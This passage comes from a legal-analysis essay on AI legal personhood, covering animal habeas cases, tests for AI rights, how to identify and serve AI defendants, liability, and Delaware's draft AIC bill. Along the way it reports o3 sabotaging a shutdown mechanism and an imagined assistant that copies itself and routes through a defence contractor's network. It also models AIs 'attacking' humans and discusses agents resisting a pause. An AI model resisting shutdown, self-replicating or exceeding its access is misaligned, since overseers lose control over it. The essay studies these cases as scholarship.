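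The justices described a Connecticut ruling that elephants lacked standing because they could not bear duties, but did not base their own decision on it. They rejected the campaigners' argument from autonomy because, in their view, habeas corpus protects those who have the status of a person, not those who pass "some type of autonomous capacity test". Their reading of the statute is weak in one respect, because Colorado's general definition of "person", which they cited, includes corporations and any "other legal entity". That definition cannot by itself confine the word to humans, so the justices had to rely mostly on the dictionary.

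In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Judge Ackerman (2025) wrote for a unanimous Michigan appeal court that refused habeas corpus to seven chimpanzees. The state's supreme court declined to review the decision in July 2026, over a dissent by Justice Welch (2026).

In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, a Pennsylvania appeal case about five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo, Judge Kunselman (2026) called the elephants "chattels", meaning movable property, and adopted the opinion of a trial judge who had looked up "person" in the state's statutes and two dictionaries. The decision is not binding precedent.

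In the most recent case, the campaigners argued in Hawaii's Supreme Court in November 2026 that two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo have a right to liberty, according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026). Fahey, who has since left the bench, supported them in the *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

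These cases give the procedural claim mixed support. As it predicts, intelligence and sentience did not decide the outcome. In New York, the majority accepted that Happy had both. But procedure had little independent effect either. The Colorado justices concluded that the elephants lacked standing because they had first decided that only humans count as persons under the statute.

### Being protected and being answerable

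Kurki's distinction between passive and active legal personhood shows where the duties argument goes wrong. A newborn has all the passive elements, which include strong protection of life and liberty and the ability to own property. The active elements are managing one's legal affairs and answering for one's wrongdoing. Tommy's supporters wanted a passive element, freedom from confinement, and Peters refused it because Tommy lacked an active one. A court that applied this reasoning consistently would have to refuse newborns that freedom too.

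The law can also impose duties on someone without granting them the matching protections. Kurki notes that the law treated enslaved people as nonpersons for most purposes but still held them liable for crimes. A legislature could similarly make AI agents liable for the damage they cause while leaving their owners free to delete them.

Kurki imagines an adult called Solveig who can own property and sign contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences, and thinks it would be strange to call her a legal person. An AI agent with a bank account, contractual powers and no protection from deletion would be in much the same position. Under Kurki's Bundle Theory, it might still count as a person for commercial purposes only.

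Whether an agent could hold rights depends partly on what a right is. According to the interest theory, someone holds a right when another person's duty serves the holder's interests. An elephant qualifies because it has an interest in avoiding pain. According to the will theory, a right is a power to control someone else's duty, as a creditor can demand payment or waive the debt. If the law allowed it, the bookkeeping agent with the unpaid $9,000 could make that choice even if it felt nothing. An elephant could not make such choices itself, though Wilson cited British lawyers who argued that a representative could make them for Happy.

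### Martin's test for digital minds

In the "Three Prong Bundle Theory", published in 2025 on the discussion forum LessWrong, Stephen Martin tries to turn the link between rights and duties into a procedure that courts could apply to AI. The proposal is not law, and no court appears to have used it. Despite the similar name, it differs from Kurki's theory, in which the elements of personhood can exist separately, because Martin ties each right to the duties that come with it.

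Under Martin's proposal, an AI system that wants to be a legal person claims one right at a time and has to prove three things:

1. It can understand the right and choose to exercise it.
2. It can understand and keep the duties attached to that right.
3. If it breaks those duties, a court or the police can impose the appropriate consequences.

In each case "can" means that some series of physically possible and legal actions would achieve the result. The system does not have to know the law already if it could learn it, for instance by asking a lawyer.

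Martin's example is a system that claims freedom of speech. If the system were an agent that writes restaurant reviews, the court would first ask whether it can make an informed and voluntary choice to speak. An agent that could learn what the right covers and decide for itself what to publish would pass this test, but a program that only prints what its user types would not.

The court then identifies the duties that nobody can escape while claiming the right. Martin picks the duty not to libel people, which means not publishing false statements that damage their reputations. The agent must show that it could understand why it may not falsely call a chef a convicted poisoner, and that it could refrain from doing so. Martin would also let the court consider whether there is good reason to think the agent intends to break its duties.

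Finally, the court supposes that the agent publishes the accusation anyway and asks whether the authorities could make it face the consequences. If they could, the agent becomes a legal person with freedom of speech and a duty not to libel. To claim another right, such as owning property, it would have to go through the questions again with a different set of duties.

The second requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because Martin asks only whether a model could keep the duty. A model that often invents facts could still keep it by checking every accusation before publishing it. Martin takes this generous standard from the treatment of humans, who can bind themselves to contracts they have barely read. But courts are generous to adults partly because they presume that adults have ordinary abilities, and they make no such presumption about software.

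For the first requirement, Martin relies on the case of Nancy Cruzan, where the US Supreme Court said that an incompetent person cannot make an informed and voluntary choice to exercise a right, and that a surrogate would have to exercise any such right for her. That passage is about who may exercise a right, so it is weak support for a rule about who can have one. Martin's test avoids the infant objection because it covers only those who claim personhood on the basis of their abilities, which a baby does not need to do. But it offers nothing to an AI system that can suffer but cannot understand its duties.

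Martin says that the third requirement makes explicit what the New York courts meant when they wrote that animals cannot be "held legally accountable". This seems wrong, because Tommy was already in a cage and the authorities could have imposed almost any consequence on him. Peters's point was that he could not be responsible for what he did. The law doesn't apply the third requirement to humans either. A foreign ambassador in Washington is immune from most lawsuits but can still own a car, sign a lease and sue a landlord.

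The requirement may still be good policy. If nobody can hold an agent liable for libel, its freedom of speech harms the people it libels. One reader of Martin's post added that people would rather deal with someone they can punish, so AI systems might choose to make themselves punishable.

### One server or many

Martin illustrates the third requirement by placing the same language model in two situations. In the first, the model runs on a single server and cannot copy or move itself. The police could easily seize or destroy it, so if it also understood its duties and could keep them, it might claim a fairly broad set of rights. In the second, somebody upgrades the model so it can spread across a network of computers. The court would have to reassess it, and its rights might shrink, even though it understands libel as well as before.

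Conversely, a model that had run on a network could claim more rights by moving to one server or a robot body, provided it could somehow prove that it had never copied itself. Its rights could also grow without any change in the model if the police acquired better tools or governments agreed to regulate computing networks.

Here a model would lose rights if it became able to escape, even if it had never tried to. Judges refuse bail to defendants who seem likely to flee, but they look at evidence about the particular defendant, and a defendant in jail is still a legal person.

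The server example also fits the libel example badly. Libel usually leads to an order to pay damages, and a model on one server may have no money. Destroying the model over a restaurant review would be grossly disproportionate.

Another reader asked whether the legal person would be the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a particular set of disks, or the data from one session. Martin replied that each digital mind would probably need a unique identifier from creation, and that systems built without one might be able to claim few rights or none. That requirement could be impossible to meet for a model whose weights anyone can download.

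If courts adopted Martin's test, the procedural claim would be much stronger, because moving a model to another computer would change its legal status even though its mind stayed the same. But the first two requirements concern the mind, and a proposal is weak evidence of what judges will do.

### Could an AI agent rely on *Lavery*?

An AI agent might understand its duties, reliably keep them, have money to pay for its mistakes and run on one machine. Its lawyer could cite Peters, who refused Tommy a right because he could not bear duties, and argue that this agent apparently can. The remark in the 2017 case about fitness to stand trial would not weaken the agent's case much either, since some current models might meet that standard.

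The dissents in Happy's favour would be less useful to an AI agent than the opinion against Tommy. Wilson emphasised suffering, which is hard to prove in a machine. Rivera based the right to be free on "the sanctity of the body and the life of autonomous beings", and the agent has no body.

The argument that an AI system should have rights because it can bear duties is still not very promising. Peters held that an inability to bear duties was enough to refuse a right, but it does not follow that the ability is enough to obtain one. Similarly, a landlord who rejects a tenant for having no income is not committed to accepting every applicant with an income.

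The phrase "bear legal duties" is also ambiguous. It could mean being able to understand and follow rules, which the agent can do, or having duties that the law has imposed. A company has no mind but bears duties in the second sense, because legislation imposes them. The agent bears none, however able it is, because the law attributes its actions to its owner. If judges mean the second sense, an AI agent can pass the test only if a legislature gives it duties, and the test does not measure agency.

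Under the reasoning in Peters's footnote, a baby can have rights because humans in general can bear duties. This reasoning is also hard to apply to AI agents, because judges would have to decide which group an agent belongs to. If the group is all software, it includes spam filters, and no judge will give a spam filter rights just because a more capable program can keep a contract. Each AI system would presumably have to qualify on its own abilities, which no human has to do.

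Judges who did not want to grant rights to AI systems that bear duties could easily refuse by limiting rights to humans. The New York courts relied on species rather than duties when faced with the objection that infants have rights but cannot bear duties. DiFiore wrote that using habeas corpus to extend personhood "beyond living humans is not a matter for the courts", which excludes machines as clearly as elephants. The D.C. Circuit similarly required authors to be human in Thaler's copyright case. Unless a statute required otherwise, most American judges would probably treat a well-behaved AI agent as the New York courts treated Happy, and hold that its good behaviour was irrelevant.

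An AI agent might fare slightly better in a dispute over money than in a petition for habeas corpus. DiFiore noted that companies cannot use habeas corpus because nobody can hold them in custody, yet they own property and sue over contracts. She distinguished companies from animals partly because companies bear duties, and an AI agent that could perform duties might try to rely on the same reasoning. Its lawyer would do better to take the argument to a legislature, which could impose the duties and grant the rights in the same statute.

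## Being identified, served and made to pay

If a legislature gave AI agents duties, somebody would still have to enforce them. Suppose the bookkeeping agent becomes a legal person and the furniture importer sues it for the $50,000 its errors cost. The importer has to name the right defendant, deliver the court papers to it, show that the court has power over it, and find something the court can take. Martin's third condition, that the authorities can impose consequences, depends on all of these steps. They are usually routine when the defendant is human, because most humans have a body, an address and some money, but an AI agent may have none of these.

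### Which copy is the defendant?

Suppose the agent makes the errors on a Monday. On Tuesday the software company copies it, along with its files and its record of every job. One copy keeps working for the importer, and the other starts keeping the books for a dental practice. The importer sues on Friday. Both copies have a record of making the errors, though only one agent existed when they were made. A court could define the party in at least five ways, and each would result in a different defendant.

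| What counts as the party | Whom the importer is suing | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The model behind both copies and behind every other agent that runs on it | A penalty would fall on agents that never touched these accounts. |
| The running instance | The process that ran on Monday | It has ended, so there is nobody left to sue. |
| The persona | Whatever software uses the agent's name | Both copies use the name, and an unrelated model could too. |
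| The account | Whichever copy kept the email address and login | The dental copy escapes, although it has the same history. |
| The agent with its memory | Both copies | One set of errors has produced two defendants, and deleting a few files might remove one of them. |

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a messier case, set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and enlists some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI visits because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and one routing decision came from a program that identified itself as a version of Claude that nobody recognises.

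Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks in such a case. "Thin" identification connects an AI system's action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identification picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own. The account is probably the best of the five candidates for thin identification, since its login and payment details should lead to the software company. Thick identification is much harder, and it matters only if the court wants to change the agent's own behaviour.

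Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why penalties need thick identification. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, a court has to punish both, or one will willingly take the blame while the other carries on. The right defendant therefore depends on what the twins want. A Brazilian court faced a milder version of this problem when a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins had fathered a child and neither would admit to it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

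It is hard to tell whether copies of an AI system share goals in this sense. In July 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial tests. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described them as the only copy. This suggests that some models treat another copy as a partial substitute for themselves, in which case deleting one copy would be a weak penalty. But the result came from changing the wording of a prompt, in models that developers have since replaced, and a judge could hardly use it to decide which of two bookkeeping agents owes $50,000.

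Companies avoid the problem because an entry in a public register, usually with a unique number, establishes each company's identity, and no one has to discover what the company "really" is. A company can replace all its directors, employees and shareholders and still owe the same debts. It can also be liable when nobody can work out which employee was at fault. When a company divides, legal documents allocate its debts between the parts, and courts can reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors.

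A legislature could write similar rules for agents. For example, it could make every copy liable for debts incurred before the copying, so the importer could collect from either bookkeeping agent, but only once. This rule would decide the case without settling which copy is the original. It would also support the procedural claim, since the agents' legal identity would depend on a rule about copying and not on their minds.

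Arbel and colleagues go further and propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners and the digital keys that authorise its actions. The managing AI system could give other systems limited keys, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A bank would only have to check the key, and would not need to know whether it was dealing with the same agent as before.

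The proposal also relies on self-interest to produce thick identity. An AI system needs computing power and money to achieve almost anything, so a system in charge of an A-corp would have reason to share its keys only with systems with the same goals. A-corps that shared keys carelessly would lose their assets and fail. Over time, the survivors should behave like single agents with stable aims, even if nobody has examined their software. This is plausible for firms that trade repeatedly, but it could take many failures, and outsiders would bear some of the losses.

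A-corps seem better suited to handling contracts than break-ins. Under the proposal, an action belongs to an A-corp only if somebody used its key. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network has no reason to show a key, so the victim would still have to find whoever sent it. Arbel and colleagues recognise that strangers cannot choose whom they deal with and that some agents will lie. They would eventually make registration compulsory, with penalties for unregistered agents and for businesses that fail to check, though these penalties would deter ordinary businesses more than criminals.

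### Delivering the papers

A plaintiff in an American federal court normally has 90 days after filing to serve a defendant within the country. A process server can hand the papers to a human defendant or leave them at the defendant's home with a suitable person who lives there. An officer or authorised agent can accept them for a company. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said the method must be "reasonably calculated" to inform the people concerned. The rules do not mention software as a recipient, although an AI agent that reads every email within seconds might be easier to inform than most humans.

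Judges have adapted these rules for defendants who exist mainly online. In *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002), the Ninth Circuit allowed a Las Vegas casino to serve a Costa Rican gambling business by email, because the business had made email its preferred means of contact.

A closer parallel is Ooki DAO, which ran a cryptocurrency trading platform and made decisions through votes by the holders of its digital tokens. It had no office and nobody authorised to accept legal papers. When the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued it in 2022, the agency submitted the court documents through the help chat box on the group's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this but also told the agency to serve at least one identifiable token holder, and it served the two founders. Nobody appeared in court for the group. In June 2023 the judge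 ordered it to pay $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

The case shows that legal papers can be validly served through a chat box, but not that software can be a defendant, because Orrick treated Ooki DAO as an association of its token holders, whom the notice had to reach. If an AI agent had no humans behind it, a message to its inbox would serve the rule's purpose only if the agent could understand the papers and respond. Service could therefore involve a modest test of ability, though a legislature could avoid this by requiring each agent to name a human or company to accept papers on its behalf.

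The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant. Under *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), a state's courts can hear a claim against an out-of-state defendant who has sufficient contacts with the state, particularly if the claim arises from those contacts. An AI agent that agreed to do an Ohio importer's accounts would probably have such contacts with Ohio, wherever it was running. A test based on contacts is useful here because a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in several countries.

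Claims unrelated to the state are harder to bring, because a plaintiff can generally bring them only where the defendant is "at home". A human is at home in their place of permanent residence, and a company is usually at home where it is incorporated or headquartered. An unregistered agent has no equivalent. A court might treat the location of its servers as its home, but its owner could move it to other servers overnight.

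If the defendant is out of reach, a court can sometimes act against property instead, as it does with ships. Alexander and colleagues explain that such a ruling binds everyone with an interest in the property, including people who never appear in court. The importer could ask a court to seize a server, or to freeze digital money that an exchange held for the agent. But if the agent held the only key to its digital wallet, the court could award the importer the money and still have no way to move it, so payment would depend on the agent's willingness to obey.

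### Who pays at present

Courts can mostly avoid the questions of how to identify an AI system, serve it and make it pay, because they treat AI systems as objects and look for a person responsible for the harm. As Alexander and colleagues explain, that person may be the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. If no person is responsible, the law treats the event as an "act of god", and the victim bears the loss.

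The Hugging Face incident, which Nippon Life's lawyers used against OpenAI in 2026, followed this pattern. The agents' apparent deliberation did not make them parties to anything, and OpenAI had to explain what had happened. Whatever one thinks about the agents' minds, OpenAI was the obvious target because it was a registered company with an address, lawyers and money.

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans responsible will not be enough. Owners may be abroad, dead, penniless or impossible to find. Even a careful and solvent owner cannot check every decision an agent makes, since the point of using an agent is to avoid making those decisions. They compare holding only humans responsible to a legal system in which only Walmart, and never the employee, could be liable for an employee's violent rampage, even though the employee is the one who knows about the plan and can most easily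 abandon it.

Making owners pay for every loss, including unpreventable ones, gives them a reason to use fewer agents, choose safer models and keep agents away from dangerous work. The comparison leaves out this advantage, which doesn't depend on identifying any individual agent. The incentive fails when the owner is missing or has too little money, a serious gap but a narrower one than the Walmart example suggests.

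### Giving an AI system something to lose

A court cannot fine a party that owns nothing, and threatening to delete a system is pointless if its owner plans to delete it anyway. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats legal personhood as a practical tool that can, among other things, create an "individual" to sanction when an AI system breaks a contract. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain in the most detail why such an individual would need rights as well as duties.

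Salib and Goldstein consider future systems that match humans at most valuable work, plan strategically and have goals their makers did not intend. Under current law, the owner of such a system may shut it down or retrain it, and has a commercial reason to do so because a better-behaved replacement would be worth more. A rational system would expect this, so a threat of punishment would not deter it further, because the worst outcome is already the likely one.

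They model the resulting conflict as a game between "humans" and "AIs". Each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI systems, and an attack by AI systems is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The numbers below are illustrative values for each outcome.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
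|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

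One possible solution is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein suppose that this right shifts 1,500 from humans to AI systems when humans exploit them and they obey, leaving humans with 3,500 and AI systems with 1,500. Obeying is then better than attacking for the AI systems (1,500 against 1,000), and exploiting them is still better for humans than leaving them alone (3,500 against 3,000). The result is a kind of peace, but a fragile one. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the right has to transfer more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better by leaving the AI systems alone, but the AI systems would respond by attacking, so no size of transfer works. AI systems would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that leaves humans so much worse off.

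Salib and Goldstein prefer the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. A single treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for work on a vaccine. Each bargain benefits both sides, so the value of continued peace grows. For example, if trade added 300 a year to each side's 3,000, peace would be worth 5,100 after seven years, more than a successful surprise attack.

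The same rights would make an ordinary lawsuit effective. An agent with $200,000 to spend on computing would have a reason to check the importer's accounts carefully, because losing $50,000 in a lawsuit would leave it less to spend on its goals. Salib and Goldstein say their argument depends only on behaviour, not on consciousness or sentience.

This supports the procedural claim against sentience but not against intelligence. A fine deters an agent only if the agent can foresee it, connect it with its own conduct and adjust. Deterrence therefore requires a good deal of agency as well as the assets needed for compensation. A spam filter with a bank account could pay damages, but the prospect of paying would not make it more careful.

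The argument also assumes the system has a long enough future. In the example above, a system that expected its developer to retire it next year would never reach the point where peace was worth more than an attack, and developers replace their models often. Trade also depends on humans having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think humans will have something to offer for longer than many people expect, because even a system that is better at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to humans and concentrating on what it does best. Property could also make a hostile system more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not prevent every conflict, and regard these rights as a foundation that could support further duties.

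Setting a penalty also requires deciding which AI systems count as a single agent. The model treats all AI systems as one player, but Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count them. They suggest that millions of copies with identical goals might be a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. In that case, taking $50,000 from one copy would be a small expense for the group, and a court would have to base the penalty on the group's total wealth. If the copies were rivals, that penalty would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

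*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, with a right as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. This might reassure a system that feared deletion, but it would also prevent creditors from seizing that property to collect a debt. American law already protects some of a human debtor's belongings, such as basic household goods, and lets creditors pursue the rest. If an AI agent owned only its weights and servers, creditors would have nothing to pursue, so a contract with it would be hard to enforce.

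### Reputation

An agent without money may still have a good reputation to lose. The law professor Wulf Kaal develops this idea in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). He sets aside whether agents should have rights and argues that, under certain conditions, the risk of losing an earned reputation can discourage misconduct.

For example, suppose an agent's record will bring in $100,000 of future work. The agent could gain $20,000 by padding an invoice, with a 30% chance of being caught and losing the record. The expected loss is $30,000, so the agent does better by being honest. But if there is a 50% chance that somebody will wrongly wipe the record whatever the agent does, the record is worth only $50,000 to it. The expected loss from padding the invoice then falls to $15,000, so the agent does better by cheating.

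Kaal applies similar reasoning to shutdown. An agent may do better by accepting a temporary pause than by resisting it, provided that it keeps its record and whatever it needs to resume, that enough of what it wants can wait, and that it would lose the record if caught resisting. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it. So does the risk that the record will be wrongfully destroyed, whether by mistake or by someone who stands to gain. Kaal concludes that it matters who can prevent such destruction. An owner who could erase the record at will would be a poor choice for that role, for the same reason that a developer would be a poor guardian for a system that was suing it.

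Reputation also depends on a reliable identity. After Tuesday's copying, both bookkeeping agents could show customers the same excellent references, and it is unclear whether one copy's fraud should count against the other. An agent that can freely abandon its record and start again under a new name has little to lose from a bad one. Customers would then have to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

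### Many small companies and one faulty model

These incentives work only if whoever controls an agent cannot easily keep its assets out of reach. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank doubts that this condition holds in a November 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats legal personhood for AI systems as a grant of limited liability, so a victim can take the AI entity's assets but not its owner's. Because such entities would cost almost nothing to create, an owner could divide a business among a great many.

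Suppose an owner has 100 bookkeeping agents and $5 million. Each agent has a 1% chance per year of an error that costs a client $500,000, so the owner should expect about one such error a year. If one company holds all the agents and all the money, the client recovers the full $500,000. If each agent is held by a separate company with $50,000, the client recovers $50,000 and bears the other $450,000, because the client can't reach the $4.95 million in the other 99 companies.

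The split also gives the owner less reason to be careful. Suppose that a checking system would cost $100,000 a year and halve the number of errors. The single company would save about $250,000 a year in damages, so it would buy the system. The owner of the 100 small companies would save only about $25,000 a year, so they would not buy it. Requiring every company to hold at least $50,000 would make no difference, because they all do already. Even if each company had two agents and $100,000, an injured client would still be $400,000 short.

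Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage owners from creating large numbers of them, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T's customers would find that a nuisance, and owners in riskier businesses have behaved differently. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran a man over. Its owner, William Carlton, allegedly controlled ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement was not enough by itself to make Carlton personally liable, though it let the injured man file a revised complaint. If a separate company for every two taxis was worth the expense in the 1960s, separate companies for AI systems would be too, since the systems can complete the registration forms themselves.

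Zucca also objects that many entities will run on the same model. Human bookkeepers make their mistakes more or less independently, so an insurer can cover one bookkeeper's losses with the premiums of the others. If a faulty update makes all 100 agents commit the $500,000 error in the same week, the losses come to $50 million. The owner's $5 million covers a tenth of that, whether one company holds the money or a hundred do.

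In that situation the developer of the model is best placed to prevent the harm, but Zucca argues that under current rules it would bear only a small fraction of the cost. The developer would take proper care only if it had to bear nearly all of the $45 million that the owner could not pay, or the full $50 million if nobody could observe how much safety work it had done. Zucca compares this with the rule that lenders who package loans for sale must keep at least 5% of the risk. That rule has a different purpose, but it shows how far existing practice is from this standard, since 5% of the unpaid loss here would be $2.25 million.

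Capital rules like those for insurers would not necessarily help. A common standard requires enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200. A shared defect expected once in 500 years could fall outside that standard, so making it even rarer would not reduce the capital a developer had to hold. Zucca therefore wants regulators to consider what capital rules encourage companies to do, as well as whether the companies stay solvent. Zucca would also add up liability across all entities under common control, and make developers pay for defects in their models and hold capital for that purpose.

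These measures could make limited liability for AI entities workable, but they put most of the burden back on humans and ordinary companies. The importer would collect its $50,000 from the agent's company if it could, then from other companies with the same owner, and from the developer if the model was defective. To apply such rules, a court would need to know who controlled each entity and which model it used, but not which of the two copies made Monday's mistake.

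## Statutes that grant or withhold a party's powers

Rules about copies, capital and common ownership would have to come mainly from legislatures. American states have so far tried two approaches. Officials in Delaware have drafted a bill that would let an AI agent run a company. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed exclusion laws, which deny AI systems legal personhood. Under both approaches, legislators settle by statute questions that a court would otherwise have to decide about a particular agent.

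### An AI agent as company manager

According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In June 2026 a state committee proposed *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft bill that would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. AICs would operate in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial whose participants can ask for exemptions from particular state rules.

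Under the draft, the AIC is the legal person and the AI agent is its manager. Suppose the software company that owns the bookkeeping agent is a Delaware corporation and wins a place in the trial. It forms an AIC, becomes the AIC's single member (in effect its sole owner), and names the agent as manager. The agent runs the business and must keep a signed record of each action it takes. The fees and contracts belong to the AIC. If the agent stops working, the software company must run the business itself and appoint another AI agent within 30 days. The AIC remains responsible for its debts throughout, so a customer doesn't have to work out which copy of the agent made a mistake.

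The draft requires little of the AI agent, which it defines as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts without routine human supervision to achieve "specific, predetermined goals". A good heating controller arguably meets this definition, while a very independent agent might not, because goals it chose for itself would not be predetermined. The committee that runs the trial must check that an applicant understands what it is testing, but nobody has to check what the agent understands. The only provision that resembles a competence test applies to human members, who lose their membership if a court appoints a guardian or finds that they cannot perform their duties.

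Even that provision would do little at first, because only organisations could apply to join the trial. The definitions also seem to limit an AIC's customers to organisations, since a "counterparty" must be an entity, which excludes individuals. An AIC could therefore keep the books of a furniture company but not of a carpenter who trades in their own name. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. A shop like that could not join Delaware's trial if it sold to ordinary shoppers.

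Delivering court papers to an AIC would be simple because every AIC needs a registered agent, a business separate from the AI agent that accepts legal documents on a company's behalf. The registered agent must have a staffed office in Delaware and already serve more than 50 companies of other kinds. It forwards the papers to the AIC and to a human representative of the member, and it keeps instructions for notifying the AI agent. If a plaintiff cannot serve the registered agent, the Secretary of State will accept the papers instead, so valid service never depends on whether the AI agent processes its messages.

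Applicants must also swear that they have the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent when the trial ends (after 24 months at most), or earlier if officials withdraw permission. An agent that could prevent its own shutdown would be ineligible even if it kept accounts well. Martin's test would have a similar effect on a model that could spread across a network.

### Who may use the power to sue

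An AIC can "sue and be sued" in its own name, and its operating agreement cannot remove this power. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (*Fortune*, July 2026), John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the company could do this "at the agent's direction". Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, a firm working with the state on the plan, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, likewise told the news site Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

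The bill does not support them on filing, because a later section provides that "only the member" may start and maintain a case in the AIC's name to enforce the AIC's rights. If the furniture importer refuses to pay the $9,000 fee, the claim belongs to the AIC, but the software company has to bring it. The agent could collect the evidence and draft the complaint, but it could not sue if the company decided that $9,000 was not worth a lawsuit.

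The draft does not, however, reserve the defence of a case for the member, and the manager runs the company's affairs, so the agent could presumably choose a lawyer and decide whether to settle. This becomes awkward when the member sues the AIC, as the draft allows, because the agent would then direct the defence against its own owner. The member could at any time retrain the agent that instructs the opposing lawyer, without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of how the agent works stays accurate. The draft provides for a guardian ad litem only to represent unidentified people who may have claims against an AIC that is closing down.

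An AIC can also lose the power to sue for a reason unrelated to anyone's abilities. It owes Delaware $1,000 a year, due on 1 June. If it misses the payment, it may still defend cases in the state's courts but may not pursue any until it pays. It would then have less capacity on 2 June than on 1 June with the same agent in charge, as the procedural claim predicts.

### Presumed knowledge and intent

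Lawsuits often depend on what a party knew or intended. In the Nippon Life case, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can have neither knowledge nor intent. The Delaware General Assembly draft would avoid most of that argument by presuming both knowledge and intent.

The draft presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. Suppose the importer's accounts show that it paid one supplier's invoice twice. The bookkeeping agent has both entries, so it is presumed to know about the double payment even if it never compared them. A more capable agent can derive more facts and is presumed to know more, which adds to the AIC's burdens but not to its powers.

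The agent is also presumed to have intended everything it did and any consequence that "an ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably have foreseen. This is harsher than the usual treatment of humans. A court would not normally conclude that a bookkeeper who carelessly emailed a client's accounts to the wrong address meant to leak them. But it would start by presuming that an AI agent that made the same mistake did intend the leak, which could turn a negligence claim into one for deliberate wrongdoing.

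Elsewhere, the bill requires the manager to sign a record of each action, and to "sign" means to act with "present intent to authenticate or adopt a record". Without the presumption about intent, anyone who wanted to escape a contract could argue that software cannot intend to sign anything.

It is unclear how far an AIC could dispute these presumptions. Good enough evidence normally overcomes a presumption, but another part of the same section says a party is "deemed" to have the presumed knowledge, and that word usually rules out evidence to the contrary. If evidence is allowed, the agent's abilities become relevant again, because experts would have to testify about what it could have derived from its training. Their testimony would bear on whether the AIC should pay but would not affect its right to be in court.

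### How much the owner can lose

The member must put enough cash or similar assets into the AIC to make it "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC must be able to pay its debts on time, hold a minimum amount in cash, and own assets worth more than its liabilities plus that minimum. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when its agent caused harm, the member is not liable merely because the AIC was its instrument. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it allowed business that it knew or should have known fell outside the AIC's stated purpose.

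TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this protection is too generous. Another law professor, Ann Lipton, questions whether it would work, according to Jenkins's *Alternative Entities* (2026). Jenkins, who writes for corporate lawyers, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

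The text gives some support to both professors' doubts. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and the bookkeeping AIC has $300,000 in cash and no debts when its agent makes an error that costs a client $500,000. On one reading, the client collects $300,000 from the AIC and bears the remaining $200,000, because the AIC had enough capital when the error occurred.

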